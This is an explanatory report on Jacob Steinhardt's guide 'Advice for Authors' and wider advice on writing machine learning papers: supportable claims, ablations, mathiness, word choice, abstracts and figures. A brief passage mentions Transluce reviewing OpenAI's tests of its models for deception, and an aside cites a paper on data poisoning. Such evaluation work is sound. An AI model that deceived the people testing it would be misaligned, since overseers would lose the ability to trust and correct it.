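# Jacob Steinhardt's "Advice for Authors" and How to Write a Machine Learning Paper

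## What the guide is and who recommends it

"Advice for Authors" is a guide to writing research papers by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The guide is on Steinhardt's Berkeley blog and was there by November 2024, when Sebastian Farquhar, a Google DeepMind researcher, linked to it in a similar guide, *How to Write ML Papers* (2024). This report was written without access to the text of "Advice for Authors", so everything here about its contents comes from the little that other people report.

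Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. His main research goal, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, is to work out the ideas that machine learning systems need to be reliable and act in line with human values. This includes security against attack and ways for a system to learn what people want. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and has also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* highlights two works: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field that he co-wrote, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test that became a standard measure of language models.

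Steinhardt has been through paper submission many times: ML Anthology's index page *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 papers under his name, the newest from 2026. He also runs a laboratory, Transluce. In November 2026, Transluce announced its first trial of working inside a company whose models it studies, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, some of its staff would review OpenAI's tests of its own models for deception and similar faults, without payment from OpenAI.

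### Conference papers and their readers

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. The authors submit a manuscript by a fixed deadline, a few other researchers review it, and the organisers accept or reject it largely on the strength of those reviews. Early careers can turn on the outcome. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, prefers to do the work for its scientific value and fit it to the reviewers' tastes at the end, but admits to being in a fortunate position there. (Nanda, also at Google DeepMind, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.)

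Most papers have similar parts. The abstract follows the title and summarises the whole paper in one paragraph. The introduction covers the same material in about a page, with more on why the problem matters and what earlier researchers did about it. Some papers then need a background section to explain existing ideas they depend on. The method section describes what the authors built or measured, such as an algorithm, a dataset or a way of analysing a model. The results section reports the experiments, with much of the evidence in figures and tables. A related work section compares the paper with similar research, and a discussion section describes the paper's limitations.

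Proofs, exact settings and extra experiments go into appendices. Nanda suggests thinking of the main text and appendices as one much longer paper, with the highlights in the first nine pages.

Farquhar puts related work right after the method or the results, while Nanda generally wants it next to last. Nanda would move it earlier only if the paper's purpose is to fill a gap or correct a mistake in that literature. Neither sees much need for a separate conclusion, though Farquhar acknowledges that some readers skip straight to it and that an author has to cater for them.

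An author has to convince reviewers first, and they are often in a hurry. *Research Paper Writing*, Nous Research's set of instructions for an AI agent, assumes that most reviewers form a judgment before they reach the method section, and warns that they have no duty to read the appendices. Nanda thinks that peer review is a poor way to find out what is true, and that reviewers tend to favour work that feels new and shiny over work that challenges their beliefs. As evidence, Nanda cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions, with unflattering results.

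Specialists read a paper differently depending on how close it is to their own work. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes this habit in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). If a paper is only loosely related, Perez reads the title, the abstract and the first figure, tries the introduction if the main idea is still unclear, and usually stops there. Perez reads a paper from start to finish, perhaps with the appendix, if it is on exactly the problem Perez is working on, but such papers are rare.

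Everyone else skims. Nanda thinks a great many people see the title, many read the abstract, some read the introduction or glance at the figures, and occasionally someone reads the whole paper. Farquhar expects most people to read no further than the abstract and many to skip the text and look at figure 1. Farquhar also considers a reader authors tend to forget, someone who read the paper a couple of years ago and wants a quick reminder.

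None of these writers gives a count, and they are less independent of one another than they look, because Nanda commented on a draft of Farquhar's guide and the instructions for the AI agent draw on both. Perez's account is at least a first-hand report of one specialist's habits. The conferences ask for more than a paper that serves skimmers. ICML asks that an expert have a good chance of understanding the paper on its own, and that the paper refer readers without the background to surveys, tutorials or books that supply it.

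### Recommendations of "Advice for Authors"

Farquhar's is the only clear recommendation of the guide by name found so far. After saying that there are many perfectly good ways to write a paper, Farquhar points readers in a single sentence to two other guides, "How To ML Paper" by the machine learning researcher Jakob Foerster and Steinhardt's "Advice for Authors". Farquhar mentions Foerster twice more, to support a way of developing a paper from nested bullet points and to endorse most of a list of common writing pitfalls, but doesn't mention Steinhardt again. So an experienced author thinks the guide is worth reading, but the recommendation doesn't show which parts of it Farquhar agrees with or uses.

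A possible second recommendation comes from *Research Paper Writing*, a "skill" for Hermes, an AI agent made by Nous Research. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, and a skill is a set of instruction files that the agent loads for a certain type of work. Orchestra Research wrote this skill, and Nous Research installs it by default, so anyone who asks Hermes for help with a paper is likely to get its advice.

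Orchestra Research lists seven sources for the writing advice in the skill, with a phrase describing what it took from each. It credits Nanda with the idea that a paper needs a narrative, Farquhar with a formula for the abstract, and George Gopen and Judith Swan with principles about what readers expect of a sentence. The entry for Steinhardt reads "Precision, consistent terminology".

Nous Research labels the link beside that entry "Writing Tips", which is not the guide's title. It could be a loose name for the same page, because Orchestra Research does not copy titles exactly. The list gives Nanda's post as "How to Write ML Papers", which drops half the real title and makes it identical to Farquhar's. But that label keeps some of the title's words, while "Writing Tips" shares none with "Advice for Authors", so it remains unclear whether the link is to Steinhardt's guide. Identifying the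 page would not be worth much anyway, since advice to be precise and to use one term for one thing could come from almost any guide to technical writing.

Elsewhere in the skill Orchestra Research gives four rules for choosing words and credits them to "Lipton, Steinhardt". Zachary Lipton is another machine learning researcher, who has a separate entry in the list of sources and who wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", a critique of the field's papers, together with Steinhardt. The rules are:

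- Be specific: write "accuracy" where "performance" would be vague.
- Drop "may" unless the doubt is genuine.
- Keep the terminology consistent throughout.
- Avoid words that make the work sound incremental, so "develop" in place of "combine".

The skill doesn't show which rule came from which source. Its list of sources describes Lipton's entry as "Word choice, eliminating hedging", so the rule about "may" might be Lipton's and the rule about terminology Steinhardt's. The first rule could fit Steinhardt's "precision" or Lipton's "word choice" equally well, and the last seems closest to "word choice". These are guesses from a few words in a table, so it would be rash to quote any of the four rules as Steinhardt's advice, let alone as the content of "Advice for Authors".

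### Recommendations of Steinhardt's advice on research

People who work on AI safety more often recommend a different piece by Steinhardt, and praise for one is easily mistaken for praise for the other. "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process" is about choosing what to do next in a research project ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It advises researchers, who don't know in advance which steps will work, to start with those that remove the most uncertainty for the time they take. Suppose a project depends on two things, each with an even chance of working, and one takes a day to test while the other takes ten. If the researcher tests the quick one first, it takes six days on average to find out whether the project can work, because half the time the quick test fails and the long one is unnecessary. Testing the long one first takes ten and a half days on average.

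Perez calls it a great post and builds most of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* around its principle. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.) With language models, a single message to a chatbot may show whether an idea is promising, while a training run would tie up computers for much longer. Perez thinks a careful researcher can gain ten or more times as much information per unit of time this way. Perez therefore tries the quickest methods first, starting with ten to a hundred messages in a chat window, then prompts with worked examples, then taking the best of many answers, then further training on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, is generally a last resort because the experiments are slow and the code is complicated.

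A commenter under the post liked the emphasis on speed but preferred Michael Bernstein's slides on what he calls velocity. The slides describe a "swamp", where a researcher is stuck because the project depends on some technique and every attempt to apply it has failed. The suggested way out is to test as many ideas as possible per unit of time. The commenter found this easier to apply to empirical alignment work than Steinhardt's approach of ruling out possibilities one by one, which is useful if a failed test really does rule something out. In deep learning, the commenter argued, it is hard and maybe impossible to refute an abstract idea by experiment, and one failed attempt yields little knowledge that carries over to the next. The commenter therefore favoured trying many distinct approaches in the hope of finding one deep insight that generalises.

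The reply agreed about velocity, but added that language model research moves so fast, and leaves so many easy problems open, that researchers should rarely be stuck on a hard one and should usually switch to an easier one if they are. That does not quite answer the point about failures, but the practical difference is small. Both sides want fast tests that take few resources, and would disagree only about how much to infer from a negative result.

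For writing papers, Perez recommends a self-written page of tips, mostly on style and clarity, which is compulsory for any paper where Perez is the main supervisor. The page ends with links to fuller guides for computer science authors, but Perez does not name them in the post.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also recommends the piece on research. In *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, the team summarises the piece's advice as doing experiments in the order that yields the most information, and says it uses this principle "all the time".

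Nanda's recommendation is the one most likely to mislead. Near the start of a long post about writing papers, Nanda refers readers to "other great advice here and here", and the context suggests that both links lead to writing guides. The first leads to Foerster's guide, but the second leads to "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process". Nanda may have meant to link to "Advice for Authors", since Farquhar had paired it with Foerster's guide in a guide that Nanda read in draft. There is no other evidence for this, and Nanda's post as it stands links to the advice on research.

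A guide like this would suit training programmes, because many of their participants are writing a first paper. Steinhardt has a mentor page, *Jacob Steinhardt*, at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced supervisors. A brief search found no programme reading lists that name "Advice for Authors", though it did not cover MATS's own lists. A 2024 MATS curriculum does link to Perez's *Tips*, as do recruitment posts from LASR Labs, a similar programme, so some trainees will meet Steinhardt's advice on research through *Tips*.

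## Deciding what the paper may claim

Before drafting a paper, an author has to decide which claims the evidence supports. Steinhardt discusses how evidence limits claims in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), a critique he and Lipton wrote for a debate workshop at ICML. An author can check a planned paper for each fault the critique describes.

Their premise is that papers are most valuable when they serve the reader, by creating knowledge that others can build on and communicating it clearly. They say such a paper has four traits. It gives intuitions but separates them from conclusions backed by evidence. It reports experiments that could rule out other explanations. It makes clear how any theory relates to its intuitive or experimental claims. Its terms have no misleading connotations and do not clash with existing definitions.

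The four faults are roughly failures on these four counts. Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from established researchers and their own papers, because students would have had less chance to respond.

### Speculation presented as explanation

Researchers often have a hunch about why a method works before they can test it. Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to printing the hunch, as long as it isn't worded like a finding. Readers assume that a statement in a scientific paper has evidence behind it, and some repeat it as fact.

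Their main case is batch normalization, a technique from 2015 that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning change in the distribution of those signals as training goes on. The inventors never specified how to measure this change, so it was unclear what would count as reducing it, even though the explanation sounded like a technical fact. Another paper from the same year nevertheless called the problem "well-known". By 2018 other researchers had evidence that the explanation was wrong.

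Steinhardt admits to two lapses of this kind. A 2017 paper on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, said that high dimensionality and irrelevant features give the attacker more room, but Steinhardt ran no experiment on the effect of dimensionality. An earlier paper used "coverage" to explain poor estimates of uncertainty but never defined the term. Steinhardt attributes both lapses to a reluctance to label intuitions as speculation when they were central to the argument.

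The good example is the paper that introduced dropout, a way of training a network with parts of it switched off at random. Its authors speculate at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but in a separate section headed "Motivation", where few readers would mistake it for a result.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors test any explanation by asking whether they would rely on it to make predictions or to get a system to work. Anyone who tried to make a prediction from internal covariate shift would first have to decide how to measure it, and would immediately notice that the explanation doesn't specify how. Authors who wouldn't rely on an explanation can still include it if they label it as a guess.

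### Gains credited to the wrong cause

A typical paper introduces a method and reports a higher score than a baseline, an existing or simpler method used for comparison. The score may have risen for reasons unrelated to the new idea. The authors may have prepared the data better or done more hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate). But reviewers reward technical novelty, so authors are tempted to present the new design as the cause.

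Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2018 study by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who re-examined published improvements in language modelling. They found that the gains came from better tuning, although the original researchers had credited new network architectures. When all the models were tuned equally well, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt think the field might have learned more from how the models were tuned than from their architectures.

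The usual protection is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part mattered. Nanda explains that if a method makes changes A, B and C to standard practice, comparing all three with none cannot show which helped, so the author should remove one at a time. Authors who skip this step can appear to have done more work than they did, because they propose three improvements when only one made the difference. Some ablations are too expensive to run, and there are other ways to understand a method. Lipton and Steinhardt also recommend studying its errors and checking whether the result holds with other settings and datasets.

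The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a team adds a new component to a standard model and tunes the result carefully. It scores 78% on a test, against 71% for the standard model as first published. With the same tuning, the standard model reaches 77%, so the new component accounts for only one of the seven percentage points.

| Possible claim | Does it survive? |
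|---|---|
| The component raises accuracy by seven points. | No. Tuning accounts for six of them. |
| The new method beats the published baseline, 78% to 71%. | It is true, but misleading unless the 77% appears beside it. |
| With equal tuning, the component adds one point on this test. | Yes, if the difference is larger than the noise. |
| Tuning alone raises the baseline from 71% to 77%. | Yes, and it is the bigger result. |
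| The component improves models of this kind in general. | No. The team tried one model on one test. |

The one remaining point may be noise. If the test has 1,000 questions, one point is ten questions, and the standard error of a 78% score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. To be confident that the gain is real, the team would need repeated runs, more questions or a question-by-question comparison of the two models. It should also try the component without the extra tuning. If that scored 72%, the component would add a point with or without tuning. If it scored 77%, the component would provide most of the gain that tuning does, and the team could make a different and perhaps more useful claim, that the component saves people the trouble of tuning.

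"The same tuning" here means the same effort, not identical settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training), warns against leaving a baseline at its default settings, which makes the new method look too good. It also warns against forcing the new method to use the baseline's settings, which may make the new method look too bad.

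The best recent evidence that this fault persists also comes from optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many researchers have claimed that their alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that AdamW's settings in several of the earlier papers were so poorly tuned that changing the learning rate alone could make training up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

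Better optimizers do exist, though. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a newer method kept a 20–30% speedup over AdamW in the same setting, and the gap grew with longer training. But *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), which reports the latest results of the AlgoPerf benchmark, attributes a large share of an optimizer's practical performance to tuning.

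Nanda attributes the problem to a natural bias, since people would rather work on their own shiny technique than on a boring baseline. Researchers also get little reward for correcting the problem afterwards. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who discovered that a new optimizer had been compared with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher documented this only on Twitter, thinking the community would not value a paper about it.

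Checking which parts of a method matter can itself be a contribution. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) examines the many tricks that researchers use in reinforcement learning for language models and recommends combining just two. Lipton and Steinhardt want reviewers to encourage such work by asking whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. They think a paper that reports one simple idea that worked and two that failed deserves more credit than a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without ablations.

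### Mathiness

Early in Lipton's time in graduate school, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing, without endorsing, reviewers' tendency to take equations as a sign of technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt call the result mathiness, a term they take from the economist Paul Romer. It means mathematics that impresses or obscures because it is only loosely connected to the claims in prose. Vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and symbols can make a weak argument look rigorous.

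One form is a theorem that doesn't support the paper's main claim. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, had strong experimental results on neural networks and a theorem about convergence (whether the method settles on a good solution) for convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem was perhaps unnecessary even if true. In 2018, other researchers showed that the proof was wrong. People kept using Adam and AdamW anyway, which suggests that few had relied on the theorem.

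Steinhardt admits that a 2015 paper of his has the same fault. It discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had limited relevance to the paper's learning algorithm but might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

Another problem is a claim that is neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. A paper on the difficulty of training neural networks cited a physics result about certain random functions with many dimensions, and stated that all their local minima (points lower than all nearby points) are likely to have an error very close to the lowest possible. This looks like mathematics, but without a theorem the reader can't tell whether the gap disappears as the number of dimensions grows or is only small in typical cases. Some authors also mention a famous theorem in passing to justify something it does not imply.

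Authors can mostly fix this by leaving such material out. They can also use the question about relying on an explanation to separate theorems that convey an insight from those included to please reviewers. If they keep a theorem, they should state which claim it supports and under what assumptions.

Even papers with this problem can win awards. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a privacy paper that won one at ICML in 2022. Critics pointed out that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result, which made the theory meaningless. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) complains that theorems about idealised cases rarely yield testable predictions about real models, and that reviewers still treat complexity as a sign of depth.

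Mathematical errors are a related problem. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading venues. The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and 54% of mistakes across all the papers were in mathematics or formulas. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83%. Many are only typos in equations, and a theorem can be correct but irrelevant, so these figures don't measure mathiness. They do suggest that reviewers let a lot of mathematics through without checking it, and adding a decorative theorem creates another opportunity for error.

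### Misused language

An author can also make a claim by accident, through the choice of a word. Lipton and Steinhardt describe three ways this happens.

A suggestive definition gives a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one. Researchers have called a task "reading comprehension" and techniques "curiosity" and "fear" (the last in one of Lipton's own papers). These names suggest that the everyday meaning applies, without any argument that it does. Claims of "human-level" performance have a similar problem. A program that classifies skin cancer at "dermatologist level" does so on test images that resemble its training images, while a dermatologist has to handle widely varying circumstances and unpredictable changes.

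Overloading a term means using it for something other than its precise, established meaning. "Deconvolution" originally meant reversing an operation called a convolution, but deep learning researchers began to use it for a different operation, and now readers often can't tell which one an author means. Batch normalization's inventors similarly used "covariate shift", an established term, for a broader kind of change.

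Suitcase words pack several meanings together. "Interpretability" has no agreed definition, so two papers that use the word may be discussing different things. "Generalization" can mean that a model does well on new examples of the same kind as its training data, or that it does well in the real world. A reader who assumes the real-world meaning when the paper intends the other will overestimate the model.

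As a precaution, an author can list the key terms before drafting, choose one meaning for each, and use the same word throughout. This fits the "consistent terminology" that the Hermes skill credits to Steinhardt. Nanda errs on the side of defining terms, and would define a specialist term such as "steering vector" but not explain what a language model is. Terms that are new in the paper should have their own section, so that readers don't take them for established ones. If the main text has no room for the definitions, a glossary in an appendix will do.

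The problem with "interpretability" continued after the 2018 critique. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 on explaining AI models. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined any goal for an explanation. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

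Human-like descriptions of AI are becoming more common. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to find computer science abstracts with at least one sentence in which "he" or "she" would suit the system better than "it". The share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. Not all of these sentences are misleading. Ibrahim and Cheng think the human comparison has often been productive, and Lipton and Steinhardt also accepted it as a source of inspiration when properly qualified. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which phrases like "the model's reasoning" led even experts to overestimate what systems could do. The researchers prefer "intermediate computations",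 which claims less.

Acronyms are a smaller nuisance of the same kind. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that about 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS titles and abstracts appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. Readers have to learn most of them for a single paper and may never see them again.

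### How strong a claim to make

Once the author knows what the evidence is about, there is still the matter of how much to assert. Nanda gives a scale of claims for this:

- An existence proof states that something happens in at least one case, and one trustworthy example is enough.
- A systematic claim states that it generally happens across a wide range of contexts.
- A hedged claim states that there is suggestive or compelling evidence for it.
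- A narrow claim states that a method is best in specified situations and for a specified goal.
- A guarantee states that something is always true. Nanda includes it only for completeness, having never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

An author can both hedge a claim, which lowers its confidence, and narrow it, which reduces its scope, so this is not quite a single scale. The team in the invented example could do both by claiming tentative evidence of a one-point gain on this test with equal tuning. Stronger claims make more interesting papers, as Nanda admits, but they need better evidence.

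Different wording can change a claim even when the evidence stays the same. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took a claim from a paper about how language models represent sentences, wrote stronger and weaker versions of it, and had a trained model score them for overstatement from 0 to 1. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence was experiments and plots. One beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. This demonstration used one hand-picked paper. An author can do the same exercise without software by writing the claim at several strengths and choosing the strongest that the results support.

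Authors most often need to decide what they may claim when they use the phrase "state of the art." Oh (2026) reports in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that at major conferences, often more than 30% of accepted papers use it in their abstracts. It usually means that a model has the best average score over a set of tasks, but readers may also assume that the lead is large, that the model wins on most tasks, and that the ranking doesn't depend on a few of them. Oh checked these three assumptions for pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, using lenient thresholds such as requiring the model with the higher average to win on more than 60% of the tasks. At least one assumption failed in over half the pairs. The failure rate was lowest, at 39%, on MMLU, a test that Steinhardt co-wrote, and reached 75% on one set of forecasting tasks.

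Oh studied leaderboards, not the wording of individual papers, so the result shows how risky the phrase is, not how often authors misuse it. The suggested replacements are "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", with the share of tasks won alongside. These changes need no new experiments. Oh cites Lipton and Steinhardt's critique among earlier warnings and concludes that "knowledge has not produced change", because publication pressure rewards bold claims and conferences don't penalise them.

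Abstracts have become more sensational. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found growing hyperbole across 17 million papers from many fields, especially since 2023, with computer science among the most affected. Word counts can't show whether the results also became more exciting, but it would be surprising if they had in every field at once.

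### Objections to the standards

Lipton and Steinhardt raise several objections to their own position. One is an analogy with training a model, which is often quicker with many noisy steps than with fewer exact ones. Perhaps a research field also progresses faster if people publish quickly and leave some mess behind. Their example is the 2012 paper on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which was a breakthrough for deep learning. The paper introduced several techniques without ablations, and some of these later turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations may not have been worthwhile. High standards might also hold back unusual ideas, which tend to be speculative, and in economics such standards can delay a single paper for years. Another possibility is that some people could produce the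 ideas and others tidy them up.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept that these points have merit, but reply that most of their standards require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They intend the standards as strong heuristics, not unbreakable rules, and would rather an author break one than leave an idea unpublished. They also doubt that loose habits caused the field's success, since many of the papers behind deep learning were careful studies of what makes training work.

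The field has since tried the noisy approach on a much larger scale. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues. AI has advanced enormously over the same period, but we can't test whether better papers would have made it advance faster.

The objection about speed is strongest for slow experiments and much weaker for wording. An author who doesn't have time to run the ablations can still add one sentence saying that nobody has yet tested which of the changes are necessary.

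## Putting the main result first

A reader may never reach a well-supported claim that first appears on page 6. Guides to writing machine learning papers therefore recommend putting the main result in the parts people read first, though the guides differ on how early it should appear.

Farquhar's *How to Write ML Papers* puts the main result in the first sentence. Nanda and Foerster (2022), in *How to ML Paper*, which Foerster has since revised, want a sentence or two of preparation first. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies machine learning, wrote *How to win a best paper award* (2026) after winning one at EuroCrypt, a cryptography conference. Carlini uses both orders and thinks a few messages should come much later. None of the people who recommend Steinhardt's guide say which order Steinhardt prefers.

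### How many results to put first

Nanda allows a paper one to three claims, because readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. Farquhar allows two to four contributions, listed at the end of the introduction in one line each (or two in a two-column layout). Carlini allows only one idea. Mensh and Kording (2017) also allow only one in *Ten simple rules for structuring papers*, a guide for scientists in general, because they think a paper with several main contributions tends to be less convincing about each.

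These limits are more similar than they seem. Farquhar counts entries in a list, and several entries, such as a method, a theorem and an experiment, could support one claim. Nanda wants multiple claims to share a theme, and Carlini allows supporting experiments and extensions.

For the invented team from earlier, the theme is the source of its seven-point gain, from 71% to 78%. The main claim is that tuning accounts for six of the points, and a second claim is that the new component may add the other one.

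### Title and abstract

Mensh and Kording call the title the most important element of a paper, since people read far more titles than papers, and want it to convey the central contribution. Carlini thinks titles hardly matter as long as they are accurate, but also estimates that a hundred people read a title for each one who reads the paper, which seems to support Mensh and Kording's view. Carlini does find titles useful as a check, because an author who struggles to write one may be trying to do more than one thing. The team could choose "Tuning Explains Most of a New Component's Gain", which gives the result to someone who reads only the title.

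The abstract has room for about five sentences, and the guides assign them differently.

| Sentence | Farquhar | Nanda | Foerster | Carlini, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the authors achieved | Something uncontroversial that places the paper in its part of the field | What they are trying to do and why it is relevant | The topic |
| 2 | Why it is hard and important | The need or open problem | Why it is hard | The problem |
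| 3 | How they did it, with keywords for specialists | The main contribution and why it is exciting | How they solve it | The results or the method |
| 4 | The evidence, with the most remarkable number | Optional detail and definitions | How they checked it, by experiment or theory | Whichever of these sentence 3 left out |
| 5 | More evidence | Evidence or further claims, one idea per sentence | | Why the work matters |
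| End | | One or two sentences on implications and strength of evidence | | |

Chris Maddison, who adapted Foerster's guide, suggests answering each of Foerster's questions in about one sentence in the abstract and one paragraph in the introduction.

Farquhar's order suits the many readers who skim, some of whom may not finish even the abstract. Nanda worries more about the illusion of transparency, an author's mistaken sense that what is obvious to them is obvious to the reader. After months on a project, the author knows what kind of paper it is, but a new reader doesn't and may misinterpret a result that comes without context. Mensh and Kording agree, and say the most common mistake in abstracts is discussing results before the reader is ready for them. They also think a claim can seem less credible if it comes before the context that supports it. But they admit that their order suits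 patient readers, and that news articles put the most exciting content first for impatient ones.

Here is the team's abstract in Farquhar's order:

> We show that tuning alone accounts for six of the seven percentage points that a new component seems to add to a standard model. Anyone who compared the published model with our tuned model that includes the component would credit the component with all seven. We put equal effort into tuning the model with and without the component. On a test of 1,000 questions, the published model scores 71%, the tuned model 77%, and the tuned model with the component 78%. The one-point gain from the component may be noise.

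And in Nanda's:

> Researchers often try to improve a standard model by adding a new component. If they also tune the new model more carefully than the old one, they can't tell which change raised the score. We show that tuning alone produces six of the seven percentage points that one new component seems to add. On a test of 1,000 questions, the published model scores 71%, the tuned model 77%, and the tuned model with the component 78%. This is preliminary evidence, from one model and one test, that authors should tune their baselines before crediting a new component.

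After two sentences of the first version, the reader knows the finding, its size and the mistake to avoid, though a newcomer may not know what tuning is or why anyone would make that comparison. The second version explains the problem first, so the reader doesn't learn whether the component helped, or even whether the paper has a result of its own, until the third sentence. Farquhar's order therefore gets an expert to the result two sentences sooner, which helps less if the title already states it.

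Carlini looked back over several important papers and found that most of their abstracts open with the topic and the problem. The second most common pattern is a claim, then the evidence, then the impact. Carlini uses this second pattern when the topic is so broad that naming it adds little, or when the paper is for a very specific audience. This is a sensible rule, and under it the team could open with the result at a machine learning conference, where everyone knows what tuning is.

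Farquhar, Nanda and Carlini all want a concrete number in the abstract. Farquhar asks for the most remarkable one, but the team's most remarkable number, the seven-point gain, is misleading without the 77%. Carlini tells authors to give the clean, true version of the result in the abstract, without hedging. Nanda also accepts some loss of nuance, but uses the ending to tell readers whether the work is a preliminary step or something they should act on, which takes only a few words and prevents a lot of misreading.

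Some software now also reads no further than the abstract. *PARNESS* (2026), which describes a system for automated research, estimates that an abstract is 30 to 50 times shorter than the body of its paper, and notes that some similar systems see only titles and abstracts when they look for relevant work. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests how well AI agents find papers that could inspire new research. In its main setting, the agents also see only titles and abstracts, so a relevant paper can look unrelated. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports that its researchers rejected some papers after reading, at most, the abstract and an AI-generated summary. Farquhar's keywords are therefore more useful than they might seem.

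### The first figure

Farquhar considers figure 1 the most important figure and wants it to convey whatever matters most. In a two-column layout, it should almost always be at the top right of the first page, across from the abstract. In a single-column layout, it should be at the top of the second page. Foerster gives "extra points" for having it on the first page.

Nanda suggests combining several key graphs, or drawing a diagram that would catch people's eye as the first image in a Twitter thread. Carlini might use figure 1 to explain the problem, figure 2 for the algorithm and later figures for the results. Which approach is better depends on whether readers already know the problem. Each figure should make sense without the text, and Carlini would split any figure that a caption can't explain.

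The team's readers do, so its figure 1 can be a chart with three bars, at 71%, 77% and 78%. Mensh and Kording would put the conclusion in the figure's title ("Tuning alone recovers six of seven points") and explain in the legend how the team reached it. A chart with only the first and last bars would be more striking, but it would mislead anyone who looks only at the figure.

Some evidence links diagrams to citations. *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications* (2021) covers papers from the 2017 meeting of ACL, a conference on language processing. Among papers with one or two diagrams, those that included a diagram of the whole system averaged 26.4 citations, compared with 7.4 for those that didn't. Papers with more than two diagrams tended to have fewer citations. But people who build a notable system have more reason to draw it, so the diagram may not have caused the additional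 citations.

### The introduction

Farquhar recommends starting the introduction with two or three sentences that restate the achievement in slightly more detail. The next two to four sentences explain the approach and how it differs from the closest earlier work. Another two to four describe the evidence and mention any that readers might want but won't get. The introduction ends with a list of contributions. It should take about a page, and never more than a page and a half.

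Nanda puts the main claim later, in the third paragraph. The first paragraph gives the topic and the motivating question, and the second gives the technical background. The case for the claim, its implications and a list of claims follow. Foerster answers the abstract's questions again in more detail, adds a list of contributions, and fills any spare space with future work. Farquhar would leave future work to the end, when readers know enough to follow it.

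Farquhar particularly dislikes opening paragraphs about how important language models are, and skips them. Nanda's first paragraph could easily turn into one. It avoids this if it leads to a question that the paper answers, rather than being general enough to open many other papers.

Carlini makes the best argument for delaying the main result. An introduction should begin a story, starting from what readers currently believe and leading them to where the new idea makes sense. If the problem is well known, "We solve X" is enough. But in 2020 Carlini submitted a paper on stealing the weights of a neural network to Crypto, a conference mostly for theoretical cryptographers. The introduction needed three pages, one more than Carlini's usual maximum, to persuade them that the problem belonged to their field.

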